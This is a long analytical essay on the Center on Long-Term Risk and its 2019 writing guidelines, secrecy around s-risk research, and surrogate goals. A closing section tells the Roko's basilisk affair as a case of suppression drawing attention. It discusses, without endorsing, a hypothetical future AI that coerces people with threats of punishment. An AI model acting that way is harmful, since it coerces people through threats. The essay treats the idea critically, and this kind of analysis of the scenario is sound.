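Knutsson summarises these replies instead of quoting them because neither organisation had given him permission to quote. A refusal to answer is weak evidence of a secret condition, because organisations often decline to discuss grants with a critic who has just accused them in public, even when they have nothing to hide. Still, if there was no such condition, both organisations could easily have said so, and both said they valued openness.

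EAF recommended works by all four people who endorsed Beckstead's text, which Knutsson regards as a sign that they were promoting one another. But the four are among the best-known defenders of the view that a long future would be extremely valuable, so an author looking for the best opposing arguments would probably have found them anyway. Beckstead told his readers to study EAF's main texts on s-risks but didn't ask them to cite those texts as a counterweight to their own views.

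Knutsson doubts that fear of violence was the only motive. Beckstead, MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom had done a lot to promote consequentialist theories, which he points out can also seem to justify killing for the sake of a better future. He argues that if they were so worried about dangerous readers, they would worry about their own readers too. This objection has some force, although Beckstead did warn that consequentialist writing on cosmic stakes carried such risks, and he recommended ideas that counteract them. But he did not ask authors to stop saying that the future could be astronomically valuable, which would have been the equivalent of what EAF asked of pessimists.

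### How others replied

EAF had already made its case in the guidelines and did not publish a point-by-point answer to Knutsson.

The essay met a mostly hostile reception on the EA Forum. One commenter thought guidelines that avoid encouraging people to end the world were very reasonable, and complained that Knutsson had hardly tried to verify his claims or given the people he accused a chance to respond. Others called the essay overlong or overdramatic, and one objected that he had published confidential messages. Someone replied that readers should argue with an essay about silencing dissent instead of just voting it down. Most of the thread concerned other parts of the essay, including a syllabus, Bostrom's CV and ghostwriting, so it hardly tested the criticism of the guidelines.

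The complaint about fairness is partly right. Knutsson contacted several of the people he accused only after publication, and later apologised for misreading a message about ghostwriting. He says he had feared for his safety and did not expect honest answers. But the complaint applies less to what he wrote about the guidelines than to the rest of the essay. He had criticised the guidelines to all four authors in July, and he quotes the September version accurately. Nobody answered the detailed questions he later asked.

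A more thorough discussion took place in December, when Vollmer posted EAF's plans for 2020 on the EA Forum. One reader had thought that EAF made a one-sided concession in return for grants. After learning more about Beckstead's text, the reader called the arrangement a "pretty good deal overall", but then began to doubt that it was equal. People who want a flourishing future should already care about futures full of suffering, so asking them to mention such futures asks little of them, whereas suffering-focused authors were to cite arguments against their own ethics. The reader asked whether Beckstead had anything comparable on suffering-focused ethics itself.

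EAF replied that he did not give suffering-focused views as a concrete example of beliefs to highlight, though he did mention flawed futures and s-risks. It thought the two texts were similar in substance, since both ask authors to mention moral uncertainty and the arguments that matter to the other side. It also expected balanced writing to persuade more people in effective altruism, and said that its recent workshops and requests for comments on drafts had engaged people more than its earlier ethical writing. It said most community feedback had been positive.

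Both sides had a point. Beckstead asks readers to flag the assumption that creating flourishing generations is very valuable, which is central to the ethical disagreement. But flagging an assumption is a smaller concession than leaving out a conclusion. Whether EAF's authors got enough in return depends on what they wanted. Those who mainly wanted more research on s-risks gained access to large audiences, experts and donors, while those who wanted to persuade people of suffering-focused ethics gave up more and got less. The same reader suggested that two organisations might be better, one for s-risks and one for suffering-focused views. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which does work on ethics, began the following year, although there is no evidence that the guidelines led to it.

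The reader also asked whether EAF would discourage people from arguing that preventing extinction should have lower priority, or from advocating voluntary human extinction. EAF replied briefly that the first seemed fine, while the second might inspire riskier content and depended a lot on framing and context. This rule is narrower than the written advice against saying that the future could be bad overall, and Knutsson might have had less to object to if EAF had written down the narrower rule.

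### How the guidelines became public

Neither set of guidelines was originally meant for general readers. EAF asked recipients to check with Torges before sharing its guidelines. Beckstead wrote that his were "not intended for publication" and gave a contact for permission to share them.

In the December post, EAF said that members of its community had asked it to make both texts transparent, and that it agreed. The copy of the plans on the Center on Long-Term Risk website still seems to have the earlier wording. There, EAF says that it intends to publish but is waiting to hear whether Beckstead's supporters will agree, and that it will release its own text at the same time. In the EA Forum version, EAF now says that it is sharing the guidelines publicly, and under the post it told readers that it had published them and that the links were in the post.

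The most likely publication date is therefore December 2019, about two months after Knutsson's essay. A note in EAF's published document gives December 2020, which a reader at the time thought was a mistake. Knutsson's website also has copies of both texts, Beckstead's version of 3 July and EAF's version of 10 September. The July version of EAF's guidelines, which Torges first sent to Knutsson, does not appear to be public.

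EAF listed its handling of the guidelines among its mistakes for the year. It said it had not sought feedback systematically enough, which left some people in its network dissatisfied, and it wished it had published the full text sooner. It had planned only a general update at the end of the year. The admission covers only the process and does not mention Knutsson or the grant, but it supports his complaint that EAF should have been open about the guidelines from the start.

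### Staff, grant recipients and academics

An employer may reasonably tell its staff how to write about the subject they work on. EAF would have to answer for an essay by one of its researchers that seemed to praise extinction, and the researcher can consider the rules before accepting the job. Readers know who employs the author and can take that into account.

By contrast, people who read a university philosopher's paper on the value of the future assume that the author has followed the argument wherever it led, and that colleagues and referees have tried to find fault with it. If the author has softened the conclusion because of a private agreement between two organisations, readers will not know to allow for it. And if several pessimistic philosophers quietly chose other topics, a student surveying the literature might conclude that hardly anyone found pessimism convincing.

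Including opposing arguments does not raise this problem, since academics are supposed to do that anyway. Vollmer and colleagues asked for more of it than usual, but only from one side. The request to avoid saying that the future could be bad overall is harder to follow. It might mean cutting a sentence from a policy article, but in population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how good or bad it is to create new lives, it can mean cutting a paper's thesis.

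Vollmer and colleagues also add social pressure by telling readers that each person's actions affect how far other groups will reciprocate, and that they hope the whole community will "pull in the same direction". An academic who publishes a gloomy paper may seem to be depriving colleagues of money, invitations and influence. Knutsson's account suggests that the pressure could also be financial, if someone did tell him that following the guidelines would make funding likely. A young philosopher without a permanent post could find the prospect of funding hard to ignore.

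EAF's defenders can reply that it only made requests. Academics often comment on one another's titles, and Knutsson says suggestions are fine at any stage of a paper. He objected to this one because it came from an organisation that had just made an agreement with its funder's representative about what to promote. He refused, and the request does not seem to have stopped the paper. If the danger of a violent reader is real, an informal request to reconsider a frightening title is also a mild measure.

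But his refusal shows only that he was able to refuse. An author who agreed to change a title or drop a topic would have had no reason to tell anyone, so the known cases cannot show how often the guidelines worked. Their publication in 2019 let readers see what EAF asked for, but not which academics agreed. An author who followed the guidelines could have said so in a footnote, as authors do with funding, and EAF could have suggested this.

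Grant recipients fall somewhere between staff and academics. EAF made six grants totalling $221,306 in its first application round in 2019, and Knutsson understood the guidelines to bind grant recipients. If so, a university researcher with a small EAF grant would have accepted a limit on all their public writing, including work that EAF had not paid for. CLR's account of its 2022 grants does not include such a condition. The condition may never have existed, CLR may have dropped it by then, or the account may be incomplete.

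### What became of the guidelines

EAF said in December 2019 that it would reassess the arrangement at the end of 2020 and might adjust it or, in the worst case, discontinue it. CLR, as the institute was called by then, postponed the reassessment into 2021. After talking to staff at Open Philanthropy, it decided to extend its commitment until at least the end of 2022. It said it had not been able to give the project the resources it wanted, and it planned a more thorough review during 2022.

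The extension took the commitment well past the two years that the 2019 grant covered, which suggests that EAF had not accepted the guidelines only for the $1,000,000. However, CLR still had reasons to keep the goodwill of Open Philanthropy, one of its main institutional funders. By 2021 CLR also depended heavily on the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which granted it about $1,240,000 that year.

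No public record of the promised review has turned up, and CLR does not appear to have announced whether it renewed the commitment after 2022, replaced it or let it lapse. The organisations that endorsed Beckstead's text do not seem to have reported what became of it either. CLR's publications since then do little to settle the question. Its papers on language models and bargaining are the sort of practical work that EAF recommended in 2019, but its researchers would have had good reasons to write them without any guidelines.

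## Does withholding research block outside scrutiny and concentrate authority?

Simon Knutsson could criticise the 2019 guidelines because someone had sent him a copy. People who have not read the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) private research cannot quote it, so they have little chance of showing that it is wrong. Critics of secrecy worry that mistakes in such work will last longer than they should, and that the few who have read it will gain epistemic authority, meaning that others accept their judgement without checking the reasons. CLR's own reviews are fairly good evidence about scrutiny, but most of the evidence about authority comes from neighbouring fields, such as biosecurity and AI safety.

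### What donors can check

In its review of 2021, CLR admitted that it did "not conduct any systematic evaluation of our research, especially from external peers". It had planned to start such evaluations that year but lacked the staff, and it thought the problem was hard to solve because its priorities were unusual. CLR also wrote in the review that much of its research was not public because of its worry about salience.

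CLR had an incomplete public record and no systematic evaluation, so outsiders had to take much of its account on trust. Either gap alone would matter less, because an organisation that publishes little can ask outside experts to read its work in confidence and report on its quality, and one that never commissions an evaluation can publish enough for readers to judge the work.

In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) evaluated its events more thoroughly than its research. It asked its summer fellows how glad they were to have taken part, and the average answer was 4.8 out of 5. People at its October retreat rated it, on average, about eight times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. For research, CLR judged subjectively that its conflict team had made "significant" progress and its other researchers "moderate" progress. Donors could learn a good deal from this about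 how participants felt about the events, but very little about whether CLR was right about the causes of conflict.

At the time, CLR was trying to raise at least $750,000. To help donors decide, it published testimonials from four people who it said had "a lot of context on our work". Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the best thinking about s-risks and AI cooperation happened at CLR, but he had been a lead researcher there until the middle of that year and still mentored its fellows. Michael Aird, a former summer fellow, mainly praised the culture and how CLR ran the fellowship. Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, said he had learnt a lot from CLR's research.

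Nate Soares was the most independent and most critical of the four. He ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk that advanced AI destroys civilisation. He was glad that someone was doing CLR's job, and had occasionally seen it make "small amounts of legible-to-me progress". He would have endorsed CLR more strongly if it had spent less effort on what seemed to him "obvious dead-ends".

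CLR deserves some credit for printing Soares's criticism. But he did not say which lines of work he thought were dead ends, so a donor could not tell whether he meant published or private work, or look up CLR's answer. The testimonials show that four informed people, whom CLR chose, thought it worth supporting. They are much weaker evidence of which of its conclusions are correct.

A large funder can learn about research without relying on publications. CLR reports that in 2022 it had fruitful conversations with people at Open Philanthropy and MIRI about research it had not yet fully written up. Someone giving $500 cannot expect the same access and may sensibly follow the larger funder. But grants don't depend only on research quality. In 2019, Open Philanthropy's published reasons for supporting CLR's parent organisation also concerned how that organisation communicated.

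CLR can reply, with some justification, that it submits papers for peer review and asks outside researchers to comment on drafts. In 2021 two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted its paper on AI systems that disagree about norms, and by the end of 2022 the AAAI conference had accepted one on commitments between bargainers. According to its research page, CLR also plans to keep getting expert feedback on its bargaining research in 2027.

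Peer review suits technical results better than strategy. A referee can find a gap in a proof, but an organisation's judgement that conflict between AI systems deserves most of its research effort rarely takes a form that a conference would review. That judgement may matter more to a donor than any single theorem.

### Surrogate goals in public

Surrogate goals are decoys meant to draw threats away from what an agent values. They are the best test of what publication can do, because CLR's researchers have discussed them in public for more than eight years. One CLR page dates Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, the post that named them, to 2017, but CLR's blog archive dates it to February 2018. Before the post appeared, critics had no public text to respond to.

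Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* was an early critique of his own proposal and described two obstacles to making it work, one of which is private information. A threatener may know things the target does not, such as the resources needed to carry out a threat against each goal. The target then has difficulty making the surrogate goal exactly as attractive to threaten as the goal it really cares about.

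After Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published their formal version in 2021, a critic described a different problem on the Alignment Forum, using the example of bandits who rob a caravan. The caravan's owner promises that the guards will treat toy guns exactly like real ones, handing over the goods just as often and, if shot, playing dead until the robbery is over. The bandits might as well use toy guns, so that nobody dies.

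The problem is that the promise reduces the caravan's expected loss from resisting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goods are worth 10 units and that the bandits shoot at half of the caravans that resist. A caravan that is shot at loses its goods, plus another 100 units if the bullet is real or 1 unit if it is a toy dart. With real guns, the caravan loses 55 units on average by resisting and 10 by surrendering, so it surrenders. With toy guns, it loses only 5.5 units on average by resisting, so the owner would now prefer the guards to fight. If the bandits expect this, they will go back to real guns.

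Oesterheld replied that he, Baumann and Conitzer knew about the problem, but conceded that they had written little in the 2021 paper about when people could overcome it. He suggested a case in which they could. Two parties each hire a lawyer to bargain for them, and sign contracts that pay the lawyers according to the result of the harmless version of the dispute. The lawyers know that the stakes are artificial but still have reason to bargain as hard as before. Another participant argued that a caravan could build a reputation for keeping its promise without any agreement from the bandits. The critic withdrew one claim but still thought that competition would push most owners towards tougher guards.

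This problem is now a central part of CLR's programme. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, discusses two possible solutions:

- **Participation independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side refused to take part in the scheme.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse.

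The caravan's owner fails the second test if the toy guns are the reason for hiring tougher guards. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent passes the first test but fails the second. It demands 60 per cent of a pie whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known beforehand that the other side would refuse. He says some researchers think the second test is important, but admits that the argument for it is not yet clear.

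He also acknowledges weaknesses in a 2024 paper he co-wrote, which gives conditions under which each side would choose to join such a scheme. Its results assume that the parties commit at the same time, that neither expects opponents who stay out to bargain harder against those who join, and that each can verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. He says one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers the other side a fallback unconditionally and so can be exploited.

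A reader can follow this idea from a blog post to a formal theory with a list of known defects, and can judge at each stage whether the answers are good enough. That would hardly be possible if the work had stayed inside CLR. The contribution of outsiders is harder to judge, because Baumann and Oesterheld raised several of the difficulties themselves, and there is no evidence that the exchange about the caravan led to the two conditions in the agenda.

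DiGiovanni writes that CLR has found, in unpublished work, that the 2024 results do not seem to depend on the parties committing at the same time, though he wants to check this more carefully. Outsiders cannot help with that check. The harm is small here, because he presents the claim as provisional and nobody has to rely on it yet.

Surrogate goals are also unusually easy to be open about, because they are a defence and involve mathematics that many game theorists understand. The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) experiments on language models have similar advantages, since anyone with the published data can repeat them. In 2026 CLR released the paper *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, which casts doubt on evidence for a method that other researchers use to prevent bad behaviour in models. Other researchers would need to see the experiments to correct work like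 this.

### A public series that few people discussed

Other published work had much less effect. The 2022 series on AI conflict by Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni appeared on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, which much of CLR's intended audience reads, but according to CLR's review it "didn't get much engagement".

The same review describes a warmer reception for Tristan Cook's model of how likely humanity is to meet alien civilisations. It received considerable attention on two forums. S. Jay Olson, who had co-written a paper on extraterrestrial civilisations, called the model "fascinating and complete", and the economist Robin Hanson encouraged Cook to publish it academically.

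The difference is probably partly due to the number of interested experts. Olson and Hanson already worked on aliens and could assess the model quickly. Few people had thought as hard about AI conflict as CLR's researchers, and a forum reader would have needed hours to check the series' argument. Readers who stayed silent may have agreed, lost interest or given up halfway, and CLR could not tell which.

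Publication therefore lets outsiders look for mistakes, but it does not make them do so. This weakens the claim that secrecy is what prevents scrutiny of s-risk research. If CLR had posted all its internal papers in 2022, most of them might also have received no response. Still, because the series is public, a researcher who becomes interested in AI conflict years later can read it and object to it.

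The praise that CLR reported for private drafts of the series also does not show that private review worked better, because reviewers are useful when they find errors, and CLR reports no objections from the draft readers. The advice that led the team to change its emphasis that year is better evidence that private criticism had some effect.

### Why a claim of danger is hard to contest

A critic who has not read a text can dispute the claim that it is too dangerous to publish only in general terms, and CLR can reply that the particular case is different. Even a critic who has read it in confidence cannot quote the passages that matter. One commentator on MIRI, which also keeps some of its ideas secret, had heard other researchers call it too cautious but could not work out who was right without knowing the secrets.

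Public criticism of secrecy in s-risk research itself is rare. The clearest example is *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, an essay whose writer thinks the benefits of discussing s-risks openly far outweigh the danger of giving a future AI system ideas. The essay argues that a "small, closed circle" is unlikely to solve any complex problem, and that when the question is this uncertain, trying many strategies is better than relying on one or two pictures of how the world works.

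One reader replied that the arguments had merit but were not new, that there were plausible answers to them, and that reasonable people could disagree about how openly to discuss the subject. The reader mainly objected that making the case in public was itself "quite unilateralist". The reader advised the writer to talk privately to people who were more worried, find out how widely opinions varied, and perhaps take the essay down in the meantime. The writer answered that such conversations had already taken place and had produced no convincing argument.

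Both positions are reasonable. As the reader pointed out, a public debate about whether to be cautious tends to favour the less cautious side, because the more cautious side withholds its most specific arguments. But if everyone followed the reader's advice, the people most worried about a hazard would hear every objection first and in private, and outsiders would seldom learn that anybody disagreed. The writer followed the advice and still could not show the public the counterarguments.

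Other critics write about AI safety in general, and their points carry over only partly. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) argues that researchers benefit from calling an idea hazardous, because the label makes the idea sound important, and lose nothing if they are wrong, because the label is never tested. People will therefore apply the label too often, sincerely or to raise their status. Colleagues also lose the chance to point out that someone has already tried the idea or that it is plainly mistaken.

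Events rarely show whether such labels are correct, even more rarely for s-risks than for AI safety. But applying them has drawbacks as well as rewards. A researcher with no publications has less to show a future employer, and CLR has told its donors that producing too little written work was a mistake. These drawbacks probably restrain a group that depends on donations, but less so when donors take the existence of secret work as a sign that the work is important.

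Another essay, *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, goes much further. It argues that no secret stays safe once two people know it, and that nothing can be extremely dangerous if everybody knows how it works. It concludes that a secret shared by several people is "basically just a power play", and that anyone who knows of one should warn the government and then make it public. The essay concedes that a secret may last a long time, though not for ever. This undermines much of its argument, because a five-year delay can be very valuable if somebody uses it to prepare a defence. Some knowledge, such as how to make a lethal pathogen, also remains dangerous when everybody has it. The essay gives no evidence about anyone's motives and does not discuss s-risk organisations.

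### From caution to deference

A group can gain authority through secrecy without seeking it. The best description of how this might happen comes from biosecurity, the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks, where a member of the effective altruist community has publicly criticised its habits.

In biosecurity even senior specialists disagree about what is hazardous, so junior people have no rule to learn, and senior people hesitate to explain their judgements in case the explanation does harm. According to the complaint, Open Philanthropy was effectively the gatekeeper for community-building in the field. Its staff were especially cautious and very short of time, so newcomers could not talk to them long enough to understand their reasoning, let alone criticise it, and deferred to them instead. One researcher described a "gospel" of a few approved interventions, and said that junior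 people kept asking whether he or she was going to work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light.

The writer illustrates the drawback with high-quality powered respirators. Supplying them to 1 per cent of the world's population, about 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each, and they would last about five years. An advocate who wants a government to spend that much has to explain which pandemic would justify it, and a detailed explanation may be hazardous. A professor sympathetic to the movement questioned how its members expected to solve a problem whose nature they could not discuss.

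A biosecurity grantmaker at another organisation agreed with much of this but thought hazards were only part of the explanation. Time, donor relationships and public relations also kept organisations from sharing their work, and these would be easier to deal with. The same is probably true of CLR, which has given ordinary reasons for much of its unpublished work.

The biosecurity complaint may apply in part to s-risk research, because some of the conditions are similar. CLR is the largest employer in a tiny field and has trained many of its newcomers. It hired three of its fourteen summer fellows in 2021, and Cook, a fellow that summer, now helps to run the organisation. That year the new managers of its grant fund included a CLR research lead and two members of CLR's board. A newcomer who doubts that CLR is right to withhold something may therefore need a job, a grant or a private document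 from the people they would be criticising.

In 2021 CLR also began advising the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which it depended on for funding, about where to make grants. There is no evidence that CLR advised on its own funding. It was satisfied with the rigour of its recommendations, but admitted that it had made no progress on systematically comparing causes and had usually investigated opportunities it heard about through its existing network. Researchers outside that network could have missed out on grants without anyone deciding against them.

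People in biosecurity have complained publicly about having to defer to others' judgement about hazards, but no former CLR fellow or grant recipient seems to have done so. Their silence is weak evidence, since people who depend on CLR have reason to keep quiet. There is better evidence that CLR tolerates disagreement. In 2022 its fund paid Samuel Martin to research whether general work on AI alignment would make work on AI conflict redundant. Martin and two others wrote the series that examined when work on AI conflict makes a difference. Baumann was also on CLR's board when he published his book.

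Deference may do more harm outside the organisation. People who want to compare s-risks with pandemics or extinction have to rely on specialists in each field, some of whom publish less than others. One effective altruist writer argues that people overestimate the risk from asteroids because experts discuss it freely, and underestimate biological risks because experts do not. Similarly, a donor who sees a detailed case for preventing pandemics but only a summary of the case for reducing s-risks may favour pandemic prevention, or may assume that the unpublished argument is stronger than it is.

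A related complaint about forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive is that keeping the arguments private wastes researchers' effort, because each has to work them out again and guess whom to trust. Some s-risk questions have fewer than ten full-time researchers, who have little time to spare for this.

### Longino's conditions for objective inquiry

The philosopher Helen Longino offers a way to judge how serious these problems are. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argues that objectivity belongs to communities rather than individuals. Every researcher relies on background assumptions, some of which reflect values, and cannot easily see them without help from people who do not share them. A community is more objective the better it meets four conditions: recognised places for criticism, standards that critics can appeal to, a readiness to change its views in response, and equal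 intellectual authority among qualified people.

Longino wrote about science in general, not s-risk research. The table applies her conditions to the best-documented part of CLR's work and to its private research on strategic questions, such as which risks matter most and when to intervene.

| Condition | Published research on bargaining | Private research on strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Places for criticism | Conferences, journals and online forums | Comments on drafts, when CLR asks for them |
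| Shared standards | Game theory and mathematical proof | Few, because the questions depend on judgements about the far future |
| Response to criticism | DiGiovanni lists assumptions to relax and an algorithm to rework | CLR reports that advice has changed its priorities, but not what the objections were |
| Equal authority | Anyone who knows the mathematics can object | CLR decides who is qualified to read the work |

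Selective disclosure does the most damage by Longino's standard in the last row. CLR has good reasons to send drafts to people who understand the subject, but those people tend to share many of its assumptions, such as that the very long-term future matters enormously and that AI will shape it. They are well placed to find a weak step in the argument, but less likely to question its premises. A historian of diplomacy or a critic of the whole approach might question them, but would hardly ever receive a draft.

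The row on standards is less favourable to CLR's critics. Nobody has an agreed method for deciding whether AI conflict is a larger source of expected suffering than malicious rulers, and publishing CLR's internal papers would not supply one. CLR said its unusual priorities made an external evaluation difficult to arrange, which is a fair point. But without an accepted test, a small group can agree on a wrong answer for years without noticing, and that is a reason to want more critics.

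### Cremer and Kemp on who gets to judge

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the study of existential risk relies too heavily on one approach, which they call techno-utopian. It combines the wish to maximise total well-being, hopes for humans enhanced by technology, and the view that the far future matters most. Its supporters are a small and unrepresentative group. Most work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and they rely on very rich donors, some of whom also hold advisory positions. Cremer and Kemp think it is dangerous to let such a group decide which risks the rest of humanity should run.

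Cremer and Kemp do not discuss s-risk organisations, which fit their description only partly. CLR depends on some of the same funding, and its researchers come from much the same circles. But people who give priority to preventing suffering reject the optimism that Cremer and Kemp criticise most, so CLR and the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) add variety to the field. If caution about expressing pessimism makes that dissent less visible, the techno-utopian view will look more widely accepted than it is.

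The two also argue that the danger of nuclear war served to justify unprecedented secrecy in the American military and intelligence services. In their view, this secrecy did little to stop the weapons from spreading but weakened democratic control. CLR, a charity of a dozen people, is only distantly comparable, since it cannot classify documents or punish anyone for a leak. The comparison would be closer if AI companies or governments adopted recommendations whose supporting arguments they had agreed not to publish.

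Cremer and Kemp also claim that diversity makes groups more accurate. They rely on work by Hong and Page, who used a mathematical model and simulations to show that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of the best individual solvers. The model assumes that members can recognise a better solution when they see one. This is often difficult in s-risk research because nobody can test which strategy would prevent a disaster a century from now. More diversity would still help to expose hidden assumptions, but the theorem does not guarantee a better answer.

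Cremer and Kemp recommend citizens' assemblies and surveys, so that the people who bear a risk can decide whether to accept it. An assembly could discuss how much weight to give to suffering, or whether charities should withhold research on threats, but it could not judge a particular withheld paper without reading it. They also warn that research on catastrophic risks can make those risks worse, so they cannot consistently object to all caution about what researchers say. Their argument is strongest against a small group that exercises this caution without outside supervision.

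Publication on its own would not spread authority very far either. As of May 2021, Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations for two of Bostrom's papers that define existential risk, and 24 for one of the few papers that propose an alternative approach. Bostrom's papers were much older, which explains part of the gap.

### When private review is good enough

Defenders of selective disclosure can point out that specialists in many fields keep dangerous details to themselves, and outsiders do not usually call this an abuse of authority. They can add that five informed people who have read the whole argument will often find more errors than a thousand who barely look at it. The reception of CLR's series on AI conflict supports this point. A confidential reviewer can also discuss the hazardous passages openly with the author, whereas on a public forum both would have to avoid them.

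The Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bomb, is the usual example of excellent research done in secret. One reading of the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued for openness, is that the project had a short-term benefit that institutions with decades of secrecy cannot repeat. The project also employed many scientists who could criticise one another, and it ended in a decisive test, because the bomb would either explode or fail. CLR has a small staff and no such test, so it depends more on private review to catch errors than Los Alamos did.

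Sharing research only with trusted insiders also creates a bottleneck. Critics in AI safety argue that a few trusted people would soon have too many requests to judge, and that most useful ideas in a young field will come from people who have not yet earned anyone's trust. Einstein was working in a patent office in 1905, and could have done little if physicists had shared their results only among themselves. S-risk research is small enough that requests are unlikely to overwhelm anyone. The point about unknown contributors is more serious because s-risk organisations want new researchers.

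The defence works best for specific technical results, such as CLR's internal benchmark of research skills. An author can say in general terms what the result is and why it is dangerous, a few experts can check both claims, and hardly anybody else needs the details to decide anything. It also works better if the reviewers include someone who doubts the hazard or the whole line of research and is free to say publicly that they still disagree. Soares's testimonial came close to this, although he was not reviewing a particular text.

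The defence is much weaker for arguments that CLR uses to ask something of other people. When CLR asks a donor to fund work on s-risks, or an author to write less about a bleak future, that person has to decide whether CLR's picture of the risks is right. Expert approval of a private paper helps them decide only if they already trust the experts. The largely unpublished research on when to intervene against s-risks belongs in this category. If sharing it would not be hazardous, CLR could let critics see considerably more of it while staying as cautious about everything else.

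## Does secrecy draw attention to what it hides?

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) withholds work mainly because attention to s-risks could do harm. One objection is that hiding or suppressing an idea gives it more attention than open, dull publication would, so withholding could defeat its own purpose.

Drawing attention to something by trying to hide it is usually called the Streisand effect. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer who had included an aerial picture of her house in a public archive documenting coastal erosion in California. Before the lawsuit, people had downloaded the picture only six times, and two of those downloads were by her own lawyers. Over the following month, more than 420,000 people visited the site.

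### Compared with what?

A secret that some people hear about has not necessarily backfired, because a published text gets readers too. What matters is which choice leads to more attention. Let A be the attention that a text would get from ordinary publication, N the attention it gets if outsiders notice that someone is hiding it, and q the chance that they notice. If an unnoticed secret gets no attention at all, hiding the text backfires on average when

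q × N > A.

Suppose an obscure forum post would have 500 readers if left alone, but 50,000 if people learned that someone had tried to hide it. Hiding it then attracts more readers on average than leaving it alone if the chance of discovery is above 1 per cent. For an essay that would have 20,000 readers if published openly, and the same 50,000 if people learned of an attempt to hide it, the chance would have to be above 40 per cent. Suppression is therefore most likely to backfire for obscure texts, which would do the least harm if published.

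Secrecy may lead outsiders to learn that a secret exists, become curious about the general subject, or find out what the text contains. How far they get depends a great deal on how the author or publisher hides the idea.

| What the author or publisher does | What outsiders can notice | Can they get the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Never writes it | Usually nothing | No, there is no text |
| Shares it quietly with chosen readers | That a private text exists, if someone mentions it | Only if someone leaks it |
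| Visibly removes or forbids it | The removal, and who ordered it | Often, from copies that readers saved |

Most famous cases of secrecy drawing attention involve the visible removal of material. CLR mostly leaves ideas unwritten or shares them quietly, so those cases may have little bearing on its practice.

### The post that LessWrong deleted in 2010

The most often cited case in discussions of information hazards took place on LessWrong in July 2010, when a user called Roko argued that a powerful and otherwise benevolent future AI might have an incentive to punish people who knew it could exist but had not done all they could to help create it. Such a threat could only influence people who had thought of it, so reading the argument would supposedly put the reader in danger. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical reptile that kills with a glance.

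Roko meant this as a reason not to build such a system. According to the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, other users generally rejected the argument. They objected that an AI system would gain nothing by punishing people for past decisions once it existed. LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also thought that humans lacked the detailed knowledge of a future AI system that such a threat would require.

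Yudkowsky nevertheless replied with an angry public comment, partly in capital letters, in which he called Roko an idiot. He then deleted the post and the discussion under it and banned the subject from the site. He explained in the comment that he wanted to spare people nightmares, which Roko had reported that one person at Yudkowsky's research institute was having, and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail. The ban lasted about five years and had ended by October 2015.

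A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to the article about LessWrong on RationalWiki, a site that criticises what its editors regard as pseudoscience and odd beliefs. The editor assumed from Yudkowsky's reaction that LessWrong's users believed the argument. The ban stopped users from explaining on their own site that they mostly did not, so RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for several years. A 2014 *Slate* article called the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time, and the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned it the same year. The singer Grimes included a character based on it in a 2015 music video.

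In *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022), a LessWrong member answering a newcomer's question recalled how the story kept circulating. RationalWiki ranked high in Google's results, so anyone who looked up LessWrong found the story there, and journalists who wrote about the site repeated it. The member said that somebody still asked about it roughly once a year.

Some members blamed Yudkowsky at the time. One wrote in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong thread about the comic, that his reaction had probably brought the idea to a hundred more people and that he could have foreseen this. The estimate of a hundred was far too low. Another suggested a page explaining what members actually thought of the idea, since RationalWiki's version was at the top of the search results.

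The thread also describes a later incident, in which Yudkowsky removed several people from a LessWrong group on Facebook without warning. Some of them had recently discussed the *Slate* article and suspected a connection. Yudkowsky replied that he had been removing everyone who made stupid comments, not only people who mocked the basilisk. One man said he had spent months wondering what he had done wrong. When people see a removal but get no explanation, they tend to guess at the reason.

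In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko and should have made clear he did not think Roko was right. He had worried that some variant of the idea that nobody had yet worked out might be harmful. He saw no benefit to anyone from discussing such ideas, so he thought the obvious procedure was to keep them off the internet. He said he would have kept quiet if he had known what would follow, but he still defended the principle.

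Yudkowsky's reasoning holds only if deletion itself does no harm. If a text has no benefit and might do even a little harm, removing it looks right. But deleting a post that people have already read, with a public comment describing it as a dangerous thought, also affects how many more people look for it, and Yudkowsky did not account for this.

It is harder to say how much of the later attention came from the ban. The nearest thing to a comparison is in RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, which says that people often posted silly extrapolations of LessWrong's ideas and that other users voted nearly all of them down and ignored them. This suggests that Roko's post would also have been ignored without the ban, though RationalWiki took part in the dispute and had done much to spread the story. The ban clearly became part of the appeal, since the headline of IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*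 advertises a banned thought experiment that readers might regret looking up. But a vengeful AI system makes a good story even without a ban, and public interest in AI was growing over the same period. The Alignment Forum article warns against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident.

Wider attention may also have been harmful. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that a blogger associated with the Zizians, a small fringe group, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. Nobody knows whether the blogger would have found the idea without the ban, but the case shows that a few people can become preoccupied with an argument most readers dismiss.

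### What controlled studies have found

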